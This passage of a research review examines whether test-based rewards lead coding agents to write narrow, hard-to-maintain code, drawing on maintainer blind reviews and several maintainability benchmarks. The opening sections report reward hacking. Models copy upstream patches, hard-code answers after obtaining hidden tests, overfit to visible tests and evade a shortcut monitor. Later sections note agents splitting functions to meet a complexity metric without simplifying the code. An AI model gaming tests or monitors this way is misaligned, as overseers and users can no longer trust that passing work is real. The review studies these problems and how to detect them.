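The total pass rate, counting clean and hacked solutions together, fell by nearly eight percentage points. Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, about 65 per cent passed without monitored training and 61 per cent with it. Clean solutions therefore appear to have become more common because the model attempted honest fixes more often, and there is no sign that it became better at them. The 65 per cent may overstate the unmonitored model's ability, though, if it used shortcuts mainly on the hardest bugs.

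The counts also came from the monitor, so any shortcut it failed to recognise was counted as clean. The team tried to limit this by having an agent review samples of the model's attempts during training and adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

More importantly for maintainability, the monitor mainly looked for attempts to find the existing fix, such as opening the original developers' patch online. A copied patch is as general and well structured as the original. The drop from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent is therefore strong evidence that monitoring can discourage cheating, but it doesn't measure how much less narrow the code became.

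The training curves show that the reward encouraged shortcuts. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts, and the clean rate fell sharply late in training. The monitored run had no such fall.

In a separate analysis by the team that is more relevant to special-casing, an automated review of another version of Qwen-Turbo found signs of overfitting to visible tests in 30 per cent of attempts. Those attempts passed 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the others. If that difference held within individual tasks, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that training would make such overfitting less common. But the pass rate may be lower because agents overfit more on hard tasks, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Attempts that retrieved a solution were much rarer, at 4.3 per cent, but passed 72.3 per cent of the time.

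Hidden tests provide this protection only while the agent cannot access them. Cursor describes an agent that obtained a benchmark's hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. Reviewers can still catch such code. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit that looks for distinctive values in both the patch and its tests, then slightly changes any input that seems to have a special case. In the February example, the auditor would notice 2024 in both places and try 2028.

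A program verifier is a stricter check than any set of tests because it requires a formal proof that code meets a written specification for every permitted input, so stored answers won't pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a verifier as a source of reward and raised a model's score on held-out problems from DafnyBench from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. The training still included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier, presumably because a model might otherwise weaken the specification. A verifier checks only correctness, so it would accept both `feb_repeated` and a version that calls `is_leap`.

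### Weak tests and short tasks

Special-casing is the clearest case of a training reward producing narrow code, but it is weaker evidence for the wider claim that rewarding tasks one at a time damages design. The task in the February example is very short, and adding two test inputs would remove the reward for both special-cased versions. Making the task longer would not do this if the tests remained weak. *SpecBench* sets long tasks, and an agent still produced a compiler that stored its answers.

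A longer task could still penalize special-casing indirectly. Code that hard-coded February as 28 days would fail once a later feature had to plan for 2028, a leap year, even if the code were easy to change.

Errors in agent-written code also seem to cause the next agent more trouble than the structure of working code does. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that models did, on average, only about one percentage point worse when building on their own verified code than when building on human code. After a single unverified mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by 18 percentage points, partly because requests that followed mistakes were harder.

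## Maintainers' reviews of patches that pass tests

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it genuinely solves its task and passes every test. But records of real pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's decision) are a poor guide to what maintainers think of the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) classified why GitHub projects rejected agents' pull requests. Technical faults accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the rejections: 2.2 per cent for poor design, 1.1 for needless complexity and 1.1 for bugs. Among the 306 rejected fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3 per cent had gone inactive. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most such requests without comment.

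Acceptance is also weak evidence of a patch's quality. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5 per cent of agents' refactorings, many of which added new linter warnings. Knowing who wrote the code also affects the decision. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactorings that preserve behaviour.

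### METR's blind review

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch they reviewed.

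METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state when each issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. They knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. Two of METR's decisions favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, and it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

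The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise a human patch that the project had merged years earlier, or notice habits typical of AI code. But METR found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this, it had maintainers look at 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. They found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

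### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

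After the adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps and the 68 per cent baseline give the approximate average test score and acceptance rates.

| Average over the five models | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Accepted by the maintainers | 23% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% |

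In its summary, METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Based on the averages in the table, that share is about 61 per cent before the adjustment and 42 per cent after it.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so the gap is well established but its size is uncertain.

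The maintainers thought many of the patches they rejected needed only a little more work. They accepted 68 per cent of the human patches but judged about 85 per cent to be at least 80 per cent of the way to mergeable. When METR counted any passing patch above the 80 per cent mark as a success, the unadjusted gap for the AI patches fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that were close to mergeable.

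The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either a strict project or a strict reviewer.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted most of the rejections by whether the patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the maintainers also frequently cited poor code quality, such as bad style or not meeting the project's standards.

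A maintainer who remembers the rule for century years would reject the earlier example `feb_narrow` as a functional failure. A patch can also break code elsewhere. Suppose an agent corrects the rounding on invoices by changing the shared price calculator. The invoice tests pass, but refunds no longer match what customers paid. A maintainer would reject `feb_repeated` for code quality because it repeats a rule the project already has.

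Better tests could catch functional failures and broken code, so poor maintainability can't account for the whole 24-point gap. But the quality group may understate how common poor code was, because each rejection had one main reason, and a patch that was both wrong and clumsy may have been counted only as wrong.

### How much of this concerns abstraction

The code-quality complaints can't all have been about abstraction. METR's category covers verbose code and departures from a project's standards, so it could include both a badly formatted line and a fourth copy of a calculation. The human patches for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average. A fix that small seldom needs a new shared function or interface, so abstraction is usually a matter of whether the fix calls a function the project already has.

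The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on each proposed change. These checks usually include tests and a linter, and contributors fix any problems they find before a maintainer reviews the patch. Some of the quality rejections may therefore have been for faults that a linter would have caught. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback.

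For these reasons, METR doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. It thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the remaining quality problems. It also tested only one harness. Newer models may do better, since the newest Claude model in the study improved mainly in code quality.

METR collected the maintainers' written comments along with their decisions. Researchers could use these to count how often a maintainer asked the author to reuse an existing function, merge duplicated code or remove an unnecessary check. That count would measure abstraction much better than the whole quality category does, and it would need no new reviews.

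### Larger changes to stricter projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, from August 2025, on much larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the developers' patches averaged over 500 lines. The model passed the developers' hidden tests in 38 per cent of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged without changes.

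| Problem found | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Most of these problems have little to do with design. Only the last row covers code that is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain, and two of the four passing attempts had that problem.

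In one of those attempts, the agent had to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters. A visible character, such as an emoji with a skin tone, can consist of several stored ones. The agent's function passed the tests. The human developer had called the project's existing function for counting visible characters, but the agent wrote a helper that listed all the boundaries between characters and counted them. The agent also added three argument type checks that METR considered redundant.

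In this patch, the agent missed a chance to reuse existing code and added a little defensive code. But it reused another of the project's functions, which finds the next boundary, and put its own loop in a separate helper. The missed reuse therefore looks more like an incomplete search of the project than a general preference for repeating code. METR estimated that the patch would take 15 minutes to fix.

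Another patch, which added a function for processing each element of an array, had almost the same structure as the human version. METR found no problems with its core function or code quality, but its tests and documentation were inadequate and it had formatting errors. METR estimated that it would take 30 minutes to fix, twice as long as the patch that missed a chance to reuse code, so a well-designed patch can still be far from ready to merge.

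METR estimated that the passing attempts needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, about a third of the time the original tasks took. The estimates were rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers and could compare each patch with the human solution. The results aren't directly comparable with the blind review's, which used smaller tasks and didn't require patches to include tests.

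### FrontierCode

Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition tried to turn maintainers' standards into a repeatable test in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task and decided what a mergeable solution must do.

One task shows how a maintainer can care about abstraction when tests can't detect it. The agent had to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds a prefix to a warning and sends it to the standard error stream, where programs print their error messages. It then had to use the function for every warning in the project. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted all of them to go through the new function. In shortened form:

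```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the rest to the error stream directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will send the whole warning to the file, while the second will split it between the file and the screen. The model wrote the abstraction it was asked for and then worked around it. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch.

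Each task has a list of such criteria. Maintainers marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them, and others as desirable. Ordinary tests check the program's behaviour, and commands run the build and the linter. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, to show that they detect the fault. A language model judges readability and design against the maintainer's instructions. When a good solution uses different names from the reference, another model adapts the tests. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

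At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. Scores have risen since, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
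|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Under this scoring, a solution gets zero if it has a bug or an unacceptable design, so a model's score of 45.5 per cent doesn't show how often its design was at fault. A more useful figure would be the share of solutions that pass all the behavioural tests but fail a design criterion.

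FrontierCode can also penalize abstraction. Its scope check limits which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change, partly to prevent unnecessary refactoring. An agent that merged four copies of a calculation without being asked might fail this check. Maintainers want small patches because these are easier to review and less likely to break something, but duplication can build up from one patch to the next.

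Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent, trains its own models, including SWE-2, and has publicly blamed test-only rewards for poor code. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, also appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article about Cognition's use of Claude. The benchmark shows no sign of favouring Cognition's model, which fell from third of the six in version 1.1 to last in version 2.0.

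Outsiders cannot easily check the scores because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page describing the benchmark, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. It also notes that different models run in different harnesses, which may explain some of the differences in their scores. Cognition's comparison with older benchmarks is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues describe the same 81 per cent improvement once as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions and once as a reduction in all grading errors.

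### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also be stricter than maintainers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks taken from the history of real projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

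Some tests required details missing from the task description, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it made after an earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified. According to Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, that audit was in February 2026, and in it OpenAI blamed flawed tests and contamination, meaning models had seen the problems or their solutions in training.

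The problems with SWE-bench Verified also affect METR's blind review. METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues, but with such a small sample, the true rate could be almost one in five. Correcting for such errors would raise the models' acceptance rates a little. Contamination could already have raised the uncorrected rates, because maintainers are more likely to accept a patch from a model that remembers the developers' fix. If so, the gap might be wider on new problems.

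Strict tests matter for training as well as for benchmarks, because they can make the reward depend on how the code is structured. Suppose a hidden test for the price calculator reads the Spanish rate directly from a table called `RATES`. The branching version would fail, but so would an equally good version whose table is called `TAX_RATES`. If the original developers had written one function per country and the tests called each by name, an agent that replaced them all with one general function would fail. Such tests favour the structure the developers chose, whether or not it was good.

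The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes would be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through. In others, the model would have guessed or remembered a detail that it wasn't given.

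### From the gap to its cause

METR's blind review and the `LOG_WARNING()` example show that tests don't check for some things maintainers value. A training reward based only on such tests doesn't measure them either. But training with a reward that doesn't measure a habit won't necessarily weaken that habit, as the REAL experiment showed with type annotations. All the models in these studies had finished training, so the maintainers might have rejected just as many patches from the same models before reinforcement learning.

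Other explanations fit the results equally well. The models may have learned an average of human styles in pretraining, while these projects have unusually high standards. The agents may not have searched the project thoroughly, or may have assumed that a request to fix a bug meant they should do nothing else. Models with similar test scores also differed in code quality, with GPT-5 well behind the Claude models, but their development differed in far more than the reward.

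METR suggested in its *Research Update* that training with automatically checked rewards might make models better at what those checks can measure than at the rest of the job. This would produce a gap between correctness and maintainability even if code quality never fell, because correctness would improve faster. The gap would then be evidence that training had neglected maintainability, but it wouldn't show that training had damaged it.

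To find out whether reinforcement learning makes code harder to maintain or merely fails to make it easier, researchers could ask maintainers to review blind the passing patches from the same model before and after training. In METR's study, maintainers accepted about 39 per cent of the passing patches. Reliably detecting a change of 10 percentage points from that level would take about 380 patches from each version, a total of two and a half times the number of AI patches reviewed in METR's study.

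Such a comparison could take much less work with FrontierCode's automatic graders. Lu and colleagues have offered the evaluation to any company that makes models, and those companies have the earlier checkpoints that outside researchers usually lack.

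## Experiments in which agents must extend existing code

A maintainer who rejects a patch is partly predicting that it will make later changes harder. Experimenters can test such predictions by assigning those changes as tasks. They can have an agent repeatedly extend its own program, or give it the same task twice, once starting from human-written code and once from agent-written code.

### Agents extending their own programs

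*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and the files it left behind, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The agent never sees the tests, and it chooses the program's internal structure because the requirements describe only external behavior.

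One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. find exact text and regular expressions (text patterns) in Python files;
2. search JavaScript and C++ files as well;
3. match code by its grammatical structure, with placeholders that can stand for any expression;
4. select matches by further rules and apply automatic fixes;
5. add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the first checkpoint has to find and rework it at the second and fifth. Putting each language behind a common interface lets the agent add a language in one place, just as it can add a country to the price calculator's table. In one published solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule.

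The benchmark has a static measure for this kind of growth, called structural erosion. It first gives each function $f$ a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity, CC, with its number of lines, SLOC:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

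Suppose a program has three functions with complexities of 4, 5 and 20 and lengths of 16, 25 and 100 lines. Their masses are 4 × 4 = 16, 5 × 5 = 25 and 20 × 10 = 200. Only the last function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 200/241, or 0.83.

A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Each line counts once, so a 100-line program with 30 duplicated lines and 20 wasteful ones, including 10 that are both, has a verbosity of 0.40.

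Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. As the agents worked through a problem, erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication grew by 96 per cent while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed, so almost all of the increase in verbosity came from repeated code.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function of complexity 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop. The loop had two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. All seven pairs followed the same template, but the agent never wrote a shared function for them, which is the same failure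 to abstract as in the price calculator example.

The agents also became less successful, passing all the tests of core functionality at 64.6 per cent of first checkpoints but only 35.5 per cent of last ones. Poor structure may have contributed, but the later requirements may also have been harder, and no agent attempted them on top of well-structured code for comparison.

### The comparison with human repositories

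Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. On average, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in these projects.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
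| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Erosion averaged 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with more than 10,000, which gives little support to the objection that famous projects have unusually strict maintainers. But all the projects were still maintained, and people may have abandoned the messiest ones long ago.

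Program size is a more serious problem because erosion is a share, so one complicated function counts for more in a small program. If the three-function program gained ten more functions like its 25-line one, its erosion would fall from 0.83 to 0.41 even though the 100-line function had not changed. The agents wrote small command-line tools and web services, which need code to read options and choose an action, while the human sample included large scientific libraries. The list of wasteful patterns also drew on verbose code seen in agents' work, which biases the verbosity score against them.

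The rates of decline are even harder to compare. One agent step adds a whole set of features to a young program, while one human step is the interval between two sampled commits, during which a large project may change little. The agents were also prompted to satisfy the specification completely and told, "That is all you need to do." Few programmers joining an established project receive such an instruction.

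A fair comparison would give programmers the same 36 problems in the same order, without telling them what comes next. Until somebody does this, the twofold difference is weak evidence that agents write worse code than people would in the same position. The growth in duplication within the agents' programs is better evidence of a problem, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

### Prompts and measurements

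The benchmark also includes an "anti-slop" prompt that forbids giant functions, long chains of branches and abnormal exception handlers. According to the paper's abstract, quality guidance reduced the initial problems by up to a third, but the detailed results show larger effects on erosion. With this prompt, average erosion fell by 34 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex (from 0.64 to 0.42), 45 per cent for GPT-5.4 (from 0.51 to 0.28) and 57 per cent for GPT-5.5 (from 0.49 to 0.21). Verbosity fell by 28 to 36 per cent.

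The prompt lowered the starting level but generally did not slow the decline. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints. The cleaner code worked no better. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 18 of the 196 checkpoints with the prompt and at 29 without it, although chance could explain part of that difference.

An agent instructed only at the start of a task must notice for itself when a function has grown too large. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), after each turn in which the agent changed code, a program listed any changed function with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to bring it under the limit. Agents in a control group received the same general message without the measurements.

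On 35 of the benchmark's problems, three models in the control group finished with average erosion of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.70. When given the measurements, all three finished below 0.01. For the fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the general message alone cut erosion by 0.38, to 0.05, leaving little for the measurements to improve. The agents given measurements also kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Agents can therefore keep their functions small through repeated extensions if they are regularly reminded to, which suggests that the steady growth reflects their default behavior more than a lack of ability.

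However, an agent can lower erosion by splitting up functions without simplifying the code. A function with a complexity of 20 contains 19 decisions. If an agent splits it into three functions with seven, six and six decisions, their complexities are 8, 7 and 7, and erosion falls to zero even though all 19 decisions remain. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging each function that had only one caller back into that caller. For the three models with high erosion, only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement then remained. Total branching did fall by 14 to 21 per cent, so the agents simplified some of the code as well as splitting it up.

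### The same task on human and agent code

Testing whether agent code is harder to build on requires keeping the next task fixed and varying only the existing code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread. They started with tasks from four benchmarks, where each task consists of a real project, a reported issue and tests for the fix.

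For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions but kept their names and parameters. A language model described the missing code, and an agent wrote it. The same agent then tried to resolve the original issue in two versions of the project, one with the developers' functions (the human-then-agent condition) and one with its own (the agent-then-agent condition).

The agent's functions had to pass the project's existing tests and still fail the tests for the reported issue, so the human and agent versions both started with the issue unresolved. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of resolved issues changed when agent code replaced human code, counting only the tasks available for all four models.

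| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Many of these figures rest on very few tasks. On FeatBench, Claude gains one task and GPT-5 loses two. The largest drop, 13.1 points for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, is 34 of 259 tasks.

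Patel and colleagues ran each agent only once per task and condition. An agent may succeed once and fail once on the same task with identical code, so some of the differences between the two conditions are luck, but luck should favour human and agent code equally often. Across the full data, the two conditions gave different results in 454 cases, and human code had the advantage in about 292 of them (64.3 per cent). An even split would be 227 each, with a standard error of about 11. Several models attempted the same tasks, so the cases aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall result, a net loss of about five percentage points with agent code.

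The differences between kinds of task are less certain. Averaged over the four models, agent code lowered the success rate by 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. One would expect this order if agents' main weakness were structure. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in that group. If the conditions give different results about equally often in every group, the difference between refactoring and bug fixes has a standard error of about three points, so it could well be due to chance.

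The researchers then used logistic regression to look for features that distinguished the cases won on human code from those won on agent code. This method estimates how much each feature changes the odds of one outcome when the other features stay fixed. Differences in the complexity and length of the first-stage code had almost no predictive value, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

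A change in how the agent's functions checked input or handled errors was a better predictor. It raised the odds that only the human version led to success by a factor of 1.83 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model identified these changes, and a human check confirmed 48 of 50 classifications. The changes included added input checks, silent default values and different exceptions, which recall the complaint about defensive code. They also included omitted checks, so the result doesn't show that excess caution was the problem.

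Together, the features explained little of the variation (a McFadden $R^2$ of 0.069, where 0 means they explain nothing). This is partly because each agent was run only once, so some of the variation was due to chance, which the code's features can't predict. The link to error handling is also weaker in individual cases. There were 262 cases in which human code won and the agent's functions had behaved differently from the developers'. A model acting as judge traced the failure to that difference in only 20.6 per cent of them.

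### Different behaviour or harder code

A more basic problem with CodeThread is that its follow-on issues and their tests arose from the human code. Suppose the developers' price calculator raises an error for an unknown country, while the agent's version silently charges no tax. The existing tests cover only Germany, France and Italy, so both versions pass. The next task is to add Spain, and its tests check the Spanish price and that Portugal, still missing from the table, raises an error. An agent can add Spain to either version in one line, but the agent's version still fails because it charges no tax for Portugal instead of raising an error.

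One of the published cases is similar. The developers' function rejected a call with two lists, but the agent's version accepted it. The follow-on change edited a different function, and the test that expected a rejection failed. The agent's code still had a fault that the existing tests missed, and nothing suggests that the code was hard to extend.

The selection of tasks also works against agent code. Patel and colleagues dropped cases in which an agent's replacement functions happened to avoid the reported bug, even though the agent had written better code than the developers. They excluded these cases because there was no second task left to perform, and most cases remained. Models may also have seen the developers' code and its fix in training. That fix suits the developers' code exactly, but an agent working on its own version has to adapt it.

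The main limitation for studying abstraction is that the agents had almost no design to do. They filled in functions whose names, parameters and places in the project were already fixed, often by following step-by-step instructions. They could still copy logic inside a function or call an existing helper.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* avoids several of these problems. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each. Reviewers checked that every hidden test followed from the written instruction, so agents shouldn't fail for not matching behaviour of the developers' code that the instruction doesn't mention. Agents attempted each later change on top of the developers' earlier patches and, separately, on top of their own.

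Over 1,996 such pairs, agents did 5.6 percentage points worse on their own code than on the developers' code, nearly the same loss as in CodeThread. But two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.5 to +6.1. The whole disadvantage appears to come from inherited mistakes. In one sequence, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly, reused the faulty logic in its next change and failed again. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

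CodeThread's agents did worse even though they too started from code that passed the existing tests. Unstated requirements in the follow-on tests could explain much of the discrepancy. SWE-Bench Pro supplied 259 of CodeThread's 406 shared tasks, and OpenAI's audit found that some of that benchmark's tests require details missing from the task description. CodeThread may also be more sensitive to structure, because its agents rewrote the same functions that the next task concerned. In SWE-Maintain, only 61 per cent of the later changes touched a file that an earlier one had changed.

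SWE-Maintain's favourable result also has a narrow scope, since its typical change is 17 lines long and no sequence has more than three changes. The agent-written code that passed every earlier test probably came disproportionately from easy changes, where design matters least. The benchmark shows that small, correct agent patches don't noticeably hinder the next agent, which agrees with *Built on Broken Assumptions*. However, the result doesn't rule out problems after thirty patches.

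### Where static and behavioural measures disagree

The problem with agent code appears large on static measures but small on behavioural ones, and the behavioural problem mostly disappears once the code is correct. Orlanski and colleagues' data show the same disagreement. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's success at the next checkpoint (−0.018), and the program's length was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion was somewhat more closely correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but length again did better (0.502). Programs also get longer as requirements accumulate, so even these correlations may reflect harder tasks.

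*Metrics-in-the-Loop* tested the effect of erosion experimentally by lowering it while keeping the tasks the same. Agents with almost no erosion did not pass more tests by the end, which suggests that high erosion did not make the next feature much harder. Agents that received the complexity report, along with a report on lines their tests had missed, passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than the control group (interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second statistical analysis found a small but significant loss. Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help over longer sequences and in larger programs, and they point out that scores on this benchmark are already close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement.

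Better structure did seem to help in an experiment with older models. Wang and colleagues built MaintainCoder, a system in which several agents plan the modules and choose design patterns before any code is written. On one set of programming problems, it raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the original tasks from 44 to 48 per cent, and its success after a change in requirements from 35.5 to 50.5 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3 on harder contest problems, success rose from 48 to 51 per cent on the original tasks and from 26.5 to 37.9 per cent after the change. The much larger gains after the change are consistent with good structure making the code easier to adapt. But the system also debugged its code against a sample test and documented it carefully, and either could have helped with the next change.

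The same experiment shows that static measures can conflict. On the contest problems, another multi-agent system, MapCoder, improved GPT-4o-mini's average Maintainability Index from 57.8 to 66.1 but worsened its cyclomatic complexity from 6.06 to 7.32. Success after the change barely moved, from 24.2 to 25.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that behavioural measures are more consistent, though this depends partly on how they count rewriting. On the first set of problems, MaintainCoder cut the share of changed lines from 140 to 29 per cent, but its programs were much longer, and the number of changed lines rose slightly, from 17 to 19.

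In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents update a project from an old version to a later one in up to 20 rounds, covering changes that had taken the developers an average of 233 days. On solved tasks, 15 of 20 models beat the human code on Pylint, a linter that mostly checks conventions, but all 20 did worse on structure, as measured by the Maintainability Index. Every model also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as investment in abstraction and modular design.

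A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told the programming agent to make only necessary changes and not to "over-develop", while the developers were free to reorganise the project. The prompt also barred the agents from running tests, which would lead them to break more working code however well they designed their changes. This affects how to interpret another of the study's results, that most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked.

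Agents can improve static scores when asked, but the gains soon stop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), five models refactored code repeatedly. Complexity and code smells fell sharply in the first pass and then hardly changed. Later passes added code and made the parts of the program more dependent on each other, which complexity scores alone would not have shown.

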